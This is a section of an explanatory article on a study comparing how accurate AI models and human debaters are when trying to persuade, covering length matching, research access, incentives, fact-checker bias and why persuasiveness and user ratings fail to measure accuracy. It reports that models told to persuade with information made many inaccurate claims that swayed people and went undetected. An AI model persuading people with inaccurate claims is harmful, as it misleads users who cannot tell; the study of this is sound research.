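### Whether the comparison was fair

The models and the debaters differed most obviously in length and speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI to their second study that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

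Simply asking for short messages didn't work well, because some models kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day to bring the overall average to the debaters' average. With *E* as the debaters' average length, *M* as the model's average so far and *p* as the share of the conversations already collected, the new target was

(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

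For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the target for the second half would be (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. The final average was 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59. This method matches only average length, so single messages could still be much longer or shorter than a person's.

With these limits, the AI's claims dropped from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, still more than twice as many as the coached debaters made in messages of about the same length. People seem to have filled their messages with other things. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. The wizards in the 2022 audit similarly filled their replies with opinions and experiences. A fact-check ignores most of this material, so it covers a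 smaller share of what people say than of what models say.

Access to information is harder to equalise. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research before the first study. The ordinary online workers had no notice. Nobody could paste text into the chat, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose each message on the spot. A model can produce a statistic without notes, though the statistic may be wrong. Comparing a model with an unprepared person mostly tests memory, whereas a doctor or a lawyer can normally look things up at work.

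A speaker's goal also affects accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues offered people cash prizes for persuading others, up to £1,000 for the best performers in most of the groups, and paid nothing extra for accuracy. They told the models to persuade by providing information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, that kind of instruction lowered the share of GPT-4o's claims rated accurate to 62%. Because both the people and the models were trying to persuade, their error rates may not apply when someone asks a friend or a chatbot an ordinary question.

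Using the same checker for both sides is necessary, but it may be less accurate for one side than the other. In the earlier study, the checker's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but that test covered only claims by AI. Pronouns and missing context make evidence harder to find, as they did on DialFact. If the human persuaders left out more context than the models did, the checker may have missed the evidence for some of the humans' true claims and underrated their accuracy. Professional fact-checkers could test this by scoring a sample of claims from both sides without knowing who made them.

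### Why persuasion and user ratings don't measure accuracy

The models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced when there were no limits on the length and speed of their replies. Their persuasiveness is weak evidence of accuracy, because accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changed minds. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

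After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Asking users whether people or chatbots were more truthful would therefore be a poor way to compare how many false claims each makes.
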